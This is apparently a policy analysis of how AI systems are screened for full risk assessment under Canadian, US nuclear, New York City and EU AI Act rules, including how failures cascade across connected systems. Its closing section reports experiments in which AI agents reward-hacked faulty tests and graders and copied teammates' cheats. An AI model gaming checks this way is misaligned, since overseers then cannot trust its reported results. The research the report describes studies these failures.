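The six criteria fit the rule p × r × L > C fairly well. The first criterion concerns L, the loss, and is based on the credible worst case, so a low expected error rate would not by itself make the detector's failure harmless. Novelty and complexity are rough substitutes for p, the chance of a serious defect, which nobody can measure before the trains run. Monitoring and reversibility affect how long a defect would keep causing harm. The sixth criterion stops an operator from looking at each change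 in isolation.

### Nuclear plants: one criterion is enough

US nuclear operators face a stricter checklist. Each plant has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents that its designers considered. The operator can change the plant without prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) only if the change needs no amendment to the technical specifications in its licence and meets none of eight criteria. The current text is in the eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*. The operator needs a licence amendment if the change would do any of the following:

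1. cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the report covers;
2. cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions;
3. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident;
4. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction;
5. create the possibility of a different type of accident;
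6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds back radioactive material;
8. depart from the report's methods of evaluation.

An improvement on one criterion cannot make up for a problem on another. Suppose an operator wants AI software to control two cooling pumps, and tests suggest that it would halve pump failures. If a faulty sensor could make the software stop both pumps at once, and the report doesn't cover that possibility, the sixth criterion alone would require an amendment. Under a points system, the reduction in ordinary failures might offset the new type of failure.

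Applying the checklist still requires judgement, because the text does not define "minimal". The NRC introduced the word in a rule published in the Federal Register (1999). Under the earlier test, even a tiny possible increase in the probability of an accident could require approval.

*A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes a July 2026 proposal by the NRC to make the rule more flexible. It would let operators use quantitative risk results to show that an increase is no more than minimal. Operators with an acceptable programme for validating their methods could also change some of those methods without NRC review. The public could comment until 31 August.

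Calculated risks are more credible for a pump than for most AI systems, because engineers have decades of data on how often pumps fail. The checklist also depends on an earlier analysis, because an operator can recognise a "different type" of accident only by comparing it with the types listed in the safety report. A new AI system has no such report, so this kind of checklist suits later changes better than a first screening.

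### What adding and counting can hide

Under the Canadian maximums, harmless answers can outweigh a catastrophic one. The 20 questions about impact cover health, rights, economic interests and the reversibility of the decision, but are worth only 52 of the 169 points. A system with the worst possible answer to all 20, and no points elsewhere, would score 30.8% and land in Level II, "moderate impact". A system with no points for impact or for the decision could reach Level III with the maximum for project, system and data (22 + 17 + 55 = 94 points). Real systems are unlikely to score this unevenly, but one very bad answer will rarely change the level, because a single impact question is worth 2.6 points on average, or about 1.5% of the total.

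Canada could keep the points but set a minimum level for some systems. For example, any system that could cause death or wrongful detention would be rated at least Level III, whatever its point total. The worst answers would then carry as much weight as they do in the nuclear checklist, while the points would still rank the ordinary cases.

A rule that requires a full analysis when a single criterion is met has its own drawback, false alarms. In an invented example, a screener checks two systems against nine criteria and has a 5% chance of wrongly ticking each criterion that doesn't apply. None of the criteria apply to the first system, which is harmless. Only one applies to the second, which is dangerous, and the screener has a 90% chance of noticing it. The calculation treats the mistakes as independent.

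| Rule | Harmless systems sent to analysis | Dangerous systems sent to analysis |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion is enough | 37% | 93% |
| Two criteria are necessary | 7% | 31% |

In this example, the two-criteria rule avoids most of the unnecessary work but misses more than two thirds of the dangerous systems. The example makes the rule look worse than it is, because dangerous systems often meet several criteria at once, as the applicant-ranking program does. The working party also allows for such misses by accepting that one criterion can sometimes be enough.

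Which mistake is worse depends on the possible loss. At a nuclear plant, an unnecessary review does little harm compared with an accident. In data protection, a strict one-criterion rule would require an assessment from an online magazine merely because it emails a daily digest to many subscribers. The working party lists this as an example of processing that probably needs no assessment.

### How an organisation can shade its answers

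In all four schemes, the organisation that wants to go ahead answers the questions first. Under Canada's instructions, a department that does not know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score, which makes a favourable answer especially easy. If four unknown answers each lowered the benefits program's raw score by three points, the score would fall from 94 to 82, or 48.5%. The program would then drop to Level II even with no safeguards, only because the department had found out less about it.

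The instruction is understandable at the start of a project, when a department cannot know much about the finished system, but it is hard to defend in the second round, just before launch. Giving unknown answers the highest score at that point would give departments a reason to find the answers.

Vague terms also leave room for interpretation. The GDPR does not define "large scale", and the working party lists factors to consider, such as the number of people and the geographical extent, but gives no figure, so a platform with three thousand plumbers could argue either way. A railway company can call a detector familiar because other operators use one, although Article 4 also treats something as novel if it is new to the company.

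Expert judgement can catch dangers that a questionnaire's designers did not think of. An engineer might know that the obstacle detector was trained on summer images and that the line is under snow for three months a year. A score would not reflect this unless the questionnaire included a question about it. But the engineer may work for the company that has already paid for the detector, and may feel pressure to call the change minor.

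Written reasons make such pressure easier to detect. Whenever a nuclear operator makes a change under the rule without an amendment, it must keep a written evaluation explaining why it didn't need one, and it must send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. The regulator can therefore review the operator's decisions that it needed no approval. The Canadian government publishes the questionnaire results, so outsiders can challenge individual answers.

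### Do organisations complete the screening at all?

The clearest evidence comes from New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023. It bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page. A bias audit is much narrower than a full risk analysis, but an employer must likewise first determine whether the law covers its tool.

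The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that says it gives a ranking the same weight as the interview can therefore conclude that it needs no audit, and it does not have to report that conclusion to anyone.

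Few employers published audits at first. About two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, used searches and tips from lawyers and auditors to find results from five companies. That number alone does not show that violations were widespread, since some employers had no such tool and others may have had good reason to think the law did not cover theirs.

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, later examined how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the city's enforcement department had found one. This difference shows that the department's own reviews were a poor guide to compliance. It does not show that half the companies broke the law, because the 17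 instances are not proven violations and a company could account for more than one of them.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the compliance reviews. According to a press release republished by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, and applicants often did not know that a tool had screened them. Complaints were therefore likely to miss the employers that had ignored the law completely. The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

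Canada's record is harder to judge because no public audit seems to have counted the systems that should have a published assessment but do not. Without that number, a long list of published assessments could reflect good compliance or merely a large number of systems. An auditor could estimate the number by sampling departments, listing all the software they use for administrative decisions, and checking how much of it has a published assessment.

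## When does the harm a failure could cause make a full analysis mandatory?

In the railway and nuclear checklists, the consequence of a failure is one criterion among several. The AI Act gives it a larger role in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts, toys and gas boilers. An AI component designed only to save fuel in a boiler can still be high-risk if a malfunction could start a fire.

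Article 6(1) of the Act governs these products. *Classification Rules for High-risk AI Systems*, a web page with the amended text, lists two conditions, and a system must meet both:

- The component condition: the AI system is itself a regulated product, or its intended use is as a safety component of one.
- The assessment condition: EU law requires an outside body to assess that product before its maker sells it.

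A product is "regulated" in this sense if one of the laws listed in Annex I of the Act covers it. These laws cover toys, lifts, gas appliances, pressure equipment, medical devices, radio equipment, cars and aircraft, among other products. Software sold on its own as a medical device is itself a regulated product, so its provider needs to check only the assessment condition. The classification is the same whether the maker builds the AI into the product or supplies it later as an update, an add-on or a remote service.

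### What is a safety component?

Article 3(14) defines a safety component as a part of a product or AI system that "fulfils a safety function" or whose failure or malfunctioning "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". The same definition applies to AI in critical infrastructure, where the main concern is how far a failure spreads.

A component passes the safety-function test if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The provider's own documents are the evidence of that intention. The European Commission gives the example of a camera system that stops an industrial robot when someone enters its work area. A program that detects worn brake parts would also qualify, because missed maintenance could injure someone.

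The failure test depends on what would happen if the system failed, so the provider has much less control over the result. The evidence is the system's architecture and a study of how the system could fail and what the effects would be. A boiler maker cannot take its burner control out of the high-risk class by describing it as an energy-saving feature, whereas the seller of an office assistant can take it out of that class by consistently excluding uses such as hiring.

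The Commission interprets "failure" broadly to include wrong outputs, such as a missed obstacle or a false alarm, as well as outages, late responses and performance that slowly gets worse. The cause can be a programming error or something external, such as data in an unexpected format. The danger must be to health, safety or property. Serious psychological trauma counts as harm to health, but purely financial loss, a damaged reputation and inconvenience do not count.

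The law firm William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* notes that the Commission treats this definition as independent of the ones in product law. A lift engineer therefore can't settle the question by checking whether lift law calls the part a safety component.

### Five examples

The table applies both tests to examples from the European Commission's draft guidelines. Most of these examples also appear on the Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* page. The table covers only the component condition.

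| AI system | Meant to prevent danger? | Could a failure be dangerous? | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas-burner optimiser | No, it saves fuel | Yes, if the design allows a malfunction to cause carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion | Yes, with such a design |
| Heating scheduler | No, it saves energy | No, the result is a cold room or a higher bill | No |
| Lane assistance in a car | Not necessarily, the maker may offer it for comfort | Yes, it could steer into another vehicle | Yes |
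| Lift door control | Not necessarily, the maker may want the lift to run efficiently | Yes, the doors could injure a passenger | Yes |
| Music recommender in a toy | No | No | No |

The burner optimiser needs a full analysis because it controls a flame. The heating scheduler only controls a timetable, so it does not need one, even though both systems may serve the same purpose in the same house.

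The table makes the scheduler look like a clearer case than it is. Most people would only be uncomfortable in a cold room, but a frail 85-year-old could become seriously ill if the heating stayed off through a January night. The Commission acknowledges in a footnote that some thermostats may qualify depending on their design and foreseeable conditions of use, particularly for children and vulnerable users. A company that sells its scheduler to care homes therefore can't assume that the general example applies.

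### How likely must the failure be?

The Commission's draft says that the likelihood of a failure must "not just be a theoretical possibility", but gives no figure. In the rule p × r × L > C, this trigger depends mostly on L, the loss. The chance of a defect, p, matters only if it is too small to take seriously.

That is easy to apply to lift doors, which can obviously hit someone. It is harder when a separate safeguard stands between the failure and the harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a burner optimiser sets a dangerous mixture of gas and air once in every 1,000 years of boiler operation. A simple sensor, which contains no AI, should then cut off the gas, but it fails to do so once in every 1,000 cases. If the two failures are independent, the chance of a dangerous event is

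1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000 per boiler per year.

If the maker has sold five million boilers, this risk means about five dangerous events a year, compared with 5,000 without the sensor, even though it looks negligible for one household. The draft doesn't say whether to count the risk per boiler or across all the boilers sold.

The texts' wording does not settle the matter either. The draft covers components whose failure "could" endanger people, while the amended Article 6 refers to failures that "would" do so. The maker could argue that a failure of the optimiser alone would not endanger anyone, because the sensor would cut off the gas. An authority could reply that the Commission defines endangerment as an increase in hazard, and that the optimiser increases the hazard somewhat.

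Leaving the protected optimiser out of the class rewards makers for adding a simple safeguard, but it is reasonable only if the sensor is independent. If one power surge could disable both parts, multiplying the two probabilities gives a figure that is far too low. To rule this out, the maker must study how the parts could fail together, which is a sizeable piece of the full analysis that screening is supposed to avoid.

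### What changed in July 2026

The European Parliament and Council amended the rules because they thought the old definition of a safety component was unclear and could make too many systems high-risk. They made four changes:

- Article 3(14) now states what a safety function is. Before, the Act used the term without explaining it.
- Article 6(1a) excludes AI that people use solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, automation, user assistance, quality control, service efficiency or performance optimisation.
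- Article 6(1b) overrides that exclusion if a failure or malfunction of the system would endanger health and safety.
- Article 6(1c) concerns the assessment condition. A product doesn't meet it if the only reason for the outside assessment is something other than health and safety, such as radio interference.

While lawmakers were negotiating, industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial trade unions, warned that a narrower definition could amount to deregulating AI that directly affects workers' safety. Article 6(1b) prevents most of that. It covers the burner optimiser, the lift doors and lane assistance, which Article 6(1a) alone might have excluded because a maker can describe them as tools for efficiency or comfort.

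Article 6(1b) can make a system a safety component because of what its failure would do, so it also weakens arguments based on the maker's intention. Article 6(1) refers to systems "intended to be used" as safety components, and a boiler maker might otherwise have argued that it never intended its optimiser to be one.

#### Damage to property alone

Article 6(1b) mentions health and safety but not property, whereas the definition in Article 3(14) still includes property. Suppose a program adjusts the pump in a heating boiler to save electricity, and a malfunction would burst a pipe and flood an empty cellar without endangering anyone. Under the definition, the program is a safety component because its failure endangers property. Article 6(1a) may nevertheless exclude it as a tool for optimisation, and Article 6(1b) does not clearly reverse that exclusion.

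An authority that wanted to include the program could make two arguments. First, Article 6(1a) covers only "non-safety related aspects", and control of a pump that can burst a pipe is arguably related to safety. Second, the preamble to the amendments says that the definition should target systems that could harm people or property. The maker would answer that the regulation mentions property in the definition but not in the exception, so the lawmakers probably left it out deliberately.

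The maker has the better argument on the wording, but its reading would oddly count a program meant to prevent burst pipes as a safety component and exclude one that can cause them. A court might therefore prefer to read "health and safety" in Article 6(1b) as shorthand for the longer phrase in the definition. Few cases will depend on this, since a failure bad enough to cause a fire or an explosion usually endangers people too. The Commission could settle most of them with one worked example in its final guidelines.

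#### Guidelines older than the law

The draft guidelines date from 19 May 2026, seven weeks before the Parliament and the Council signed the amendments. Lawmakers had reached a provisional deal by 8 May, according to a union statement reposted in EAKL's *AI Omnibus deal weakens worker safety protections* (2026), and parts of the draft closely resemble the final text. The draft explains a safety function in nearly the same words as the new Article 3(14), and it excludes radio interference.

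However, the draft quotes the old definition and does not discuss how Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b) fit together, so its examples are good evidence of the Commission's approach but are not an interpretation of the law now in force. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a vendor's guide, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

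### Why checking your own product does not lower its class

EU product laws usually let the maker of a simple, low-risk product do its own conformity assessment. Riskier products need a *notified body*, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to assess them. For certain products, some laws, including those on toys and machinery, let the maker do the assessment instead if it applies official standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements.

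In the Commission's view, the assessment condition depends on whether lawmakers put a type of product under stricter scrutiny. A toy maker that checks its own product therefore can't avoid the high-risk class by arguing that the law does not "require" an outside assessment. If the risk class depended on which procedure the maker chose, two companies could sell identical toys, and only the one that hired a notified body would have to do the full risk analysis.

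The word "required" gives the toy maker some support, but the rest of the law favours the Commission. The preamble to the EU's toy safety regulation states that the choice of procedure should not affect the classification. The amended Article 43(3) of the AI Act also sets rules for makers who check their own products containing high-risk AI. Those rules would be largely pointless if checking your own product took the AI out of the high-risk class.

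Under Article 43(3), a maker that is allowed to check its own product can still do so after a high-risk classification, without hiring a notified body. To keep that option, it must also apply standards, or specifications adopted by the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. But these standards don't exist yet. The only one published so far covers quality management, which is a separate duty.

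If the standards are still missing when the rules for products take effect in August 2028, Article 43(3) will be hard to follow. One sentence allows makers to check their own products only if they have applied such standards. Under another, they don't have to choose an outside assessment just because a product contains high-risk AI, but a cautious toy maker would hire a notified body anyway.

### Dangerous products that need no outside assessment

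The assessment condition makes screening easy, because a maker can look up the answer in the law that covers its product. But that law may reflect how dangerous the product was before it contained AI. A smart door lock that could trap people in a burning house might well be a safety component, but if it needs an outside assessment only because of its radio, Article 6(1c) keeps it out of the high-risk class. Its maker then has no duty under the AI Act to carry out the full analysis.

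Lawmakers can also shrink the class without amending the AI Act. During negotiations on the 2023 Machinery Regulation, they cut the number of machinery categories subject to outside assessment from 25 to six, according to industriAll Europe. The cut has less effect under the Commission's reading, which also counts machinery that makers may check themselves only if they apply official standards.

Machinery law partly solves the problem of older risk categories. *‘Don’t Stop Me Now’*, a page on the website of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, says the machinery regulation requires an independent assessment of machinery that uses AI in safety-related functions. A machine may therefore need an independent assessment only because it uses AI. Radio equipment law could do the same for smart locks.

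### How machinery left the direct regime

For products in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and toys, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply directly, including the risk analysis under Article 9. For products in Section B, such as cars, aircraft and trains, the Act does little more than determine which systems are high-risk. Matching requirements are to be added to each sector's laws later. Lane assistance can therefore be high-risk without Article 9 applying to the carmaker.

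The July 2026 amendments moved machinery from Section A to Section B. An AI safety component in a forklift can still be high-risk under Article 6(1), but the resulting duties will come from the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. The Commission must add these duties through a *delegated act*, a secondary law that either the Parliament or the Council can block. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) lists what the new rules must reflect, including risk management, data governance, technical documentation, quality management, monitoring after sale and serious incident reporting.

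| | AI safety component in a lift | AI safety component in a forklift |
|---|---|---|
| What decides whether it is high-risk | Article 6(1) of the AI Act | Article 6(1) of the AI Act |
| Where the AI requirements come from | The AI Act itself | A delegated act under the Machinery Regulation |
| When they are due to apply | 2 August 2028 | By 2 August 2028 |
| What happens if the Commission is late | They apply anyway | No AI-specific requirements until it acts |

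Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers that follow the standards written for the AI Act are presumed to meet the corresponding machinery requirements. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) stresses that manufacturers must carry out risk assessments even before the standards exist, and that they should consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

#### The trade unions' objection

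*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a warehouse worker driving a forklift with AI emergency braking. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes, but the system does not recognise the colleague as a person and the brake does not engage. The driver stops just in time. Nobody can tell whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault, because the forklift kept no record.

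Ståhl and Romani, leaders of the European Trade Union Confederation, argue that the amendments leave such systems without an equivalent set of AI rules until the delegated act arrives. They accept that the AI Act's standards will provide some continuity, but point out that "standards cannot replace the law". Standards can only explain how to meet requirements that the law creates. They want a timetable from the Commission and a guarantee that no safeguard gets weaker in the transfer.

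The AI Act's requirements for lifts and toys do not apply before August 2028 either, which weakens the objection that moving machinery to Section B leaves a gap until then. If machinery had stayed in Section A, the forklift maker would have had the same two years without binding AI rules. The amendments postponed the requirements for all these products by a year.

The worry about what happens afterwards is stronger. The Commission was late with its draft guidelines, and the standards organisations missed two deadlines, according to the European Parliament's research service. A late delegated act would leave the forklift without AI-specific rules while the lift had them. The Parliament or the Council could also reject the act, and the Commission would have to start again.

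The delegated act must reflect the AI Act's rules on automatic logs, so it should cover the record missing in the forklift example. But the list of provisions to carry over omits Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, including employers' duty to inform workers' representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. A warehouse could therefore introduce AI braking without telling them, unless another law requires notice.

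#### The case against double regulation

*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks, sets out the case for the change. A forklift maker could have faced one conformity assessment for the AI braking component under the AI Act and another for the whole machine under the Machinery Regulation. Now there should be a single assessment under the law that machinery engineers already use. EUROGIP says the change is meant to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, and that the result will depend on what the delegated act contains.

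Having all the rules in one law is an advantage, especially for a small manufacturer. The argument about two assessments is less convincing, because Article 43(3) already makes the AI requirements part of the product's ordinary assessment for everything in Section A. Other provisions let manufacturers add AI risks to their existing risk and quality management systems. The amendments also let the Commission, under Article 2(13), limit AI Act duties for Section A products if the law for that sector protects people equally well. Lawmakers could have relied on this power to remove overlaps for machinery while keeping the AI Act's requirements as a fallback.

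They did reject a much broader change. The European Parliament had proposed moving every law in Section A to Section B, but no member state supported the idea, according to an April negotiating paper by the Council of the EU (2026). The move would have stopped the AI Act's own risk analysis from applying directly to AI in lifts, toys or medical devices.

Nobody seems to have shown how large the burden on machinery makers would have been. industriAll Europe asked for evidence that it was disproportionate. The preamble to the amendments says only that applying both laws "might lead to overlaps" and does not estimate the cost.

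## When do the knock-on effects of a failure count?

A forklift that fails to brake injures whoever is in front of it, but a failure in software that keeps an electricity grid stable can harm people far away, because water pumps, traffic lights and hospitals all need power. The AI Act accounts for such knock-on effects mainly through the entry on critical infrastructure in Annex III. Otherwise, providers mostly assess one system at a time, so a danger that arises from the connection between two systems can be missing from both analyses.

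A *cascading failure* is a failure in one system that causes or worsens failures in others that depend on it. In a *common-cause failure*, several systems fail together because of something they share, even if none of them affects the others. A single system can also do great damage without any other system failing. All three could happen in one hospital:

- **Cascade:** the cooling breaks down, and the servers overheat and shut down.
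- **Common cause:** a flood in the basement ruins both the main generator and the backup generator beside it.
- **One large failure:** a program that calculates drug doses gives 500 patients too much, while everything else works normally.

The remedies differ. A second cooling unit could stop the cascade, but a third generator in the basement would flood with the others, so the hospital would need one on a higher floor.

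### What makes a cascade likely

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable in systems with both tight coupling and complex interactions. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) applies this theory to AI. Coupling is the number and strength of the connections between parts. When it is tight, a failure can reach the next part before anyone has time to step in. Interactions are complex when parts affect each other in ways that operators find hard to predict, for example through feedback loops.

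The table gives Williams and Yampolskiy's ratings of the risk of such an accident, with their examples.

| | Simple interactions | Moderately complex | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Medium (dams, railways) | High | Catastrophic (nuclear and chemical plants) |
| **Medium coupling** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Loose coupling** | Low (most manufacturing) | Low | Medium (universities) |

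The ratings are a poor guide to how much damage an accident would do. Williams and Yampolskiy rate the movements of a robot vacuum cleaner "medium", the same as a dam, and separately estimate the damage the vacuum could do at a few hundred dollars. That estimate was too low. They add in a footnote that a similar robot had since become tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free.

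Whether people can stop a cascade depends on how much time they have, how much they can see, how closely they are watching and whether they can correct the fault. Automated stock trading leaves almost no time, while an assembly line usually leaves at least a few seconds. If operators cannot easily correct an AI system's failure or switch the system off, Williams and Yampolskiy recommend a backup that does not use AI.

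The theory has a well-known counterexample in organisations that run tightly coupled, complex systems for long periods without a major accident, by training constantly, keeping spare equipment and routinely reporting small problems. An accident may still be inevitable, but that matters little if the expected wait is longer than the system's life. Ratings of coupling and complexity are also subjective, since a system that seems complex to a newcomer may seem simple to an experienced operator. The ratings are therefore useful for deciding where to look more closely, but they would make a poor legal threshold.

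### A better risk score can make a hospital less safe

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, describes an imaginary hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. Each system has passed its own conformity assessment and works acceptably alone.

1. System A estimates, before an operation, the patient's risk of death or serious complications.
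2. System B suggests how much anaesthetic to give, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
3. System C monitors patients on the ward. It raises the alarm early for high-risk patients and later for low-risk ones, so that false alarms don't exhaust the staff.
4. System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly on the basis of C's estimates.

A's vendor then releases a routine update that makes the score more accurate for elderly patients. Suppose the old version gave an 80-year-old a 12% risk and the new one gives a more accurate 8%. The cutoff for "high-risk" is 10%, so the patient now counts as low-risk. B becomes less cautious with the anaesthetic, and C waits until the patient's pulse reaches 130 instead of 110.

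C's vendor set the limit at 130 when the low-risk group contained few patients like this one. If the patient starts bleeding internally at night, the alarm may come too late. D may also have given the patient's intensive-care bed to someone else, because C reported no deterioration.

Nobody has changed B, C or D. A's vendor described this kind of update in its original assessment, so the update probably isn't a substantial modification, and no vendor has to repeat its conformity assessment. EU medical device law does require devices intended for use together to be safe in combination, so the vendors of B and C should have checked the connection before they sold their systems, but they checked it with the old version of A.

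### How errors add up

Suppose each of the four systems is right for 99% of patients. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four are right for a given patient is

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.961, or about 96%.

At least one system is therefore wrong for about 390 of every 10,000 patients, although each vendor can truthfully advertise 99%.

Errors are not independent if the systems share a cause of failure, such as a mislabelled blood sample whose result all four use. The next table keeps each system at 99% and changes only the share of its errors whose cause makes all four fail at once.

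| Errors with a shared cause | All four right | All four wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 1 patient in 100 million |
| Half | 97.5% | 1 patient in 200 |
| All | 99% | 1 patient in 100 |

When the two systems' errors share more causes, more patients get through without any error, but the remaining errors are much more dangerous. A hospital may rely on the ward alarm to catch a patient after system A underestimates their surgical risk, but it can't do so if the same blood sample caused both systems to err.

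The vendors might also have built their products on the same AI model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents built on the same model tend to share blind spots, which makes them worse at correcting each other's errors.

A cascade has a similar effect. Suppose A is wrong for 1% of patients, and C is wrong for 1% of patients when A is right but 50% when A is wrong. Both are then wrong for 1 patient in 200, compared with 1 in 10,000 if their errors were independent. C's vendor would not notice this if it tested C only with correct risk scores, because C would be right 99% of the time in those tests.

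### Where EU law counts cascades

Annex III lists AI safety components used in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission explains on its AI Act service desk that if these components fail, they could endanger lives and cause "appreciable disruptions in social and economic activities".

According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the draft guidelines, the entry applies only if the organisation that uses the system is a "critical entity". Member states designate these entities under the European Union's *CER directive* (2022), which covers the resilience of essential services. An incident at the entity must be able to cause significant disruption, and the authorities judge this by:

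- the number of people who rely on the service;
- how far other sectors depend on it;
- how severe the effects on the economy, the environment, public safety or health would be, and how long they would last;
- the entity's market share;
- the geographic area affected;
- the alternatives available.

How much other sectors depend on a service directly measures how far its failure could cascade. A power company that supplies three hospitals and a waterworks would score higher on this measure than one that supplies only holiday homes.

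However, the criteria apply to each entity separately, which makes common causes harder to identify. If forty small grid operators use the same control software, one faulty update could disrupt all of them at once, even if none is large enough to be designated.

Tying the high-risk class to designation also creates practical problems. Agence Europe's *Critical infrastructures* reported in September 2025 that most governments had not yet implemented the directive. If a government is late in designating a water company, the company's AI pressure sensor may fall outside the high-risk class, no matter how many people the company serves. The provider must also classify its system before selling it, but McCann FitzGerald notes that a customer need not disclose whether it is a critical entity. The customer can instead ask for a system that meets the high-risk requirements.

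#### The forecast that could destabilise a grid

Designation concerns the organisation. For the AI system itself to be high-risk, the Commission requires a direct link to potential harm. Its service desk gives the example of a system that forecasts imbalances between electricity supply and demand, for instance for the next 15 minutes, under human supervision. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead the operator and electricity traders, affect the grid's stability and disrupt the supply, but it considers the system not high-risk "due to lack of a direct link between the system and potential harm".

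A grid operator can be a critical entity because its failure would spread to hospitals, yet the forecast that might start that failure needs no full analysis because the harm would be indirect. This exclusion of indirect harm comes from the word "directly" in the Act's preamble. The definition of a safety component requires only that a failure endanger people or property, and a blackout clearly endangers a patient on a ventilator at home.

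The Commission has a good reason to limit which knock-on effects count. Almost any program at a grid operator could contribute to a blackout through enough intermediate steps, and the operator keeps reserves for bad forecasts. But directness is hard to judge, and two providers could easily describe the same system for detecting anomalies in grid data in ways that lead to different classifications. The Commission counts such a system as high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability. It excludes one whose anomalies a human operator checks to "enrich the decision-making process".

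The time available to catch a failure might be a better test than how directly the failure causes harm. If an operator has two days to notice a bad forecast, a full analysis is probably unnecessary. If a bad forecast can unbalance the grid within 15 minutes, the provider should have to show that reserves or an independent safeguard would stop the failure from spreading.

### Experiments with AI agents

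Researchers can now watch failures spread in networks of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks largely on their own and often use each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Honest agents failed the test or reported it, while others cheated by writing code just to pass it, which the instructions forbade.

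Vaid found that only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 33% cheated in the first round when they worked in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. The record was still empty in that round, so they had nobody to copy. The reason was a sentence in the team instructions stating that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid showed this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, and after Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did. This was a common-cause failure, since every agent had read the same sentence.

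After the first cheat, cheating spread to other agents. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Review by an AI did not fully stop the spread. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated, even though the cheat they saw was nearly always marked as rejected.

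Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters among the other agents grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. In networks where the honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12% at the end. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

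Most of the increase in cheating probably came from what agents saw their neighbours do, because in a separate test with teams of 256 and an empty record, only 2 of 159 agents cheated. All these agents ran on the same model, so a shared weakness might still explain some of the cheating. The cascade also had limits, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem.

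The choice of model matters a great deal. In all 84 cases where Claude Opus 5.5 saw a test accept a cheat, it reported the faulty test. A few agents like this might stop a cascade in a mixed network, but Vaid did not test such a network.

A Google DeepMind experiment shows how fast a failure can spread when nothing slows it down. According to a timeline quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), 100 agents worked together on 71 open problems and correctly solved 37 in about an hour. One agent then found a flaw in the automatic grader, and within 27 minutes the grader had accepted false solutions to the other 34. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* explains that the platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. Although only 14% of the agents cheated, 48% of the results were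 worthless. According to tbreak, a technology site, about 24% of the agents tried to expose the fraud but had no tools to stop it.

Unintentional errors can spread too. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tested six software frameworks for teams of agents by planting an error in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six, every agent eventually adopted the error, even in some teams with a designated reviewer. The error probably looked more trustworthy than an ordinary mistake because it was in the instructions.

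The evidence from real incidents is weaker. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that used a message board to share ways to cheat. They were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat, so the board may have encouraged misbehaviour that had begun without it.

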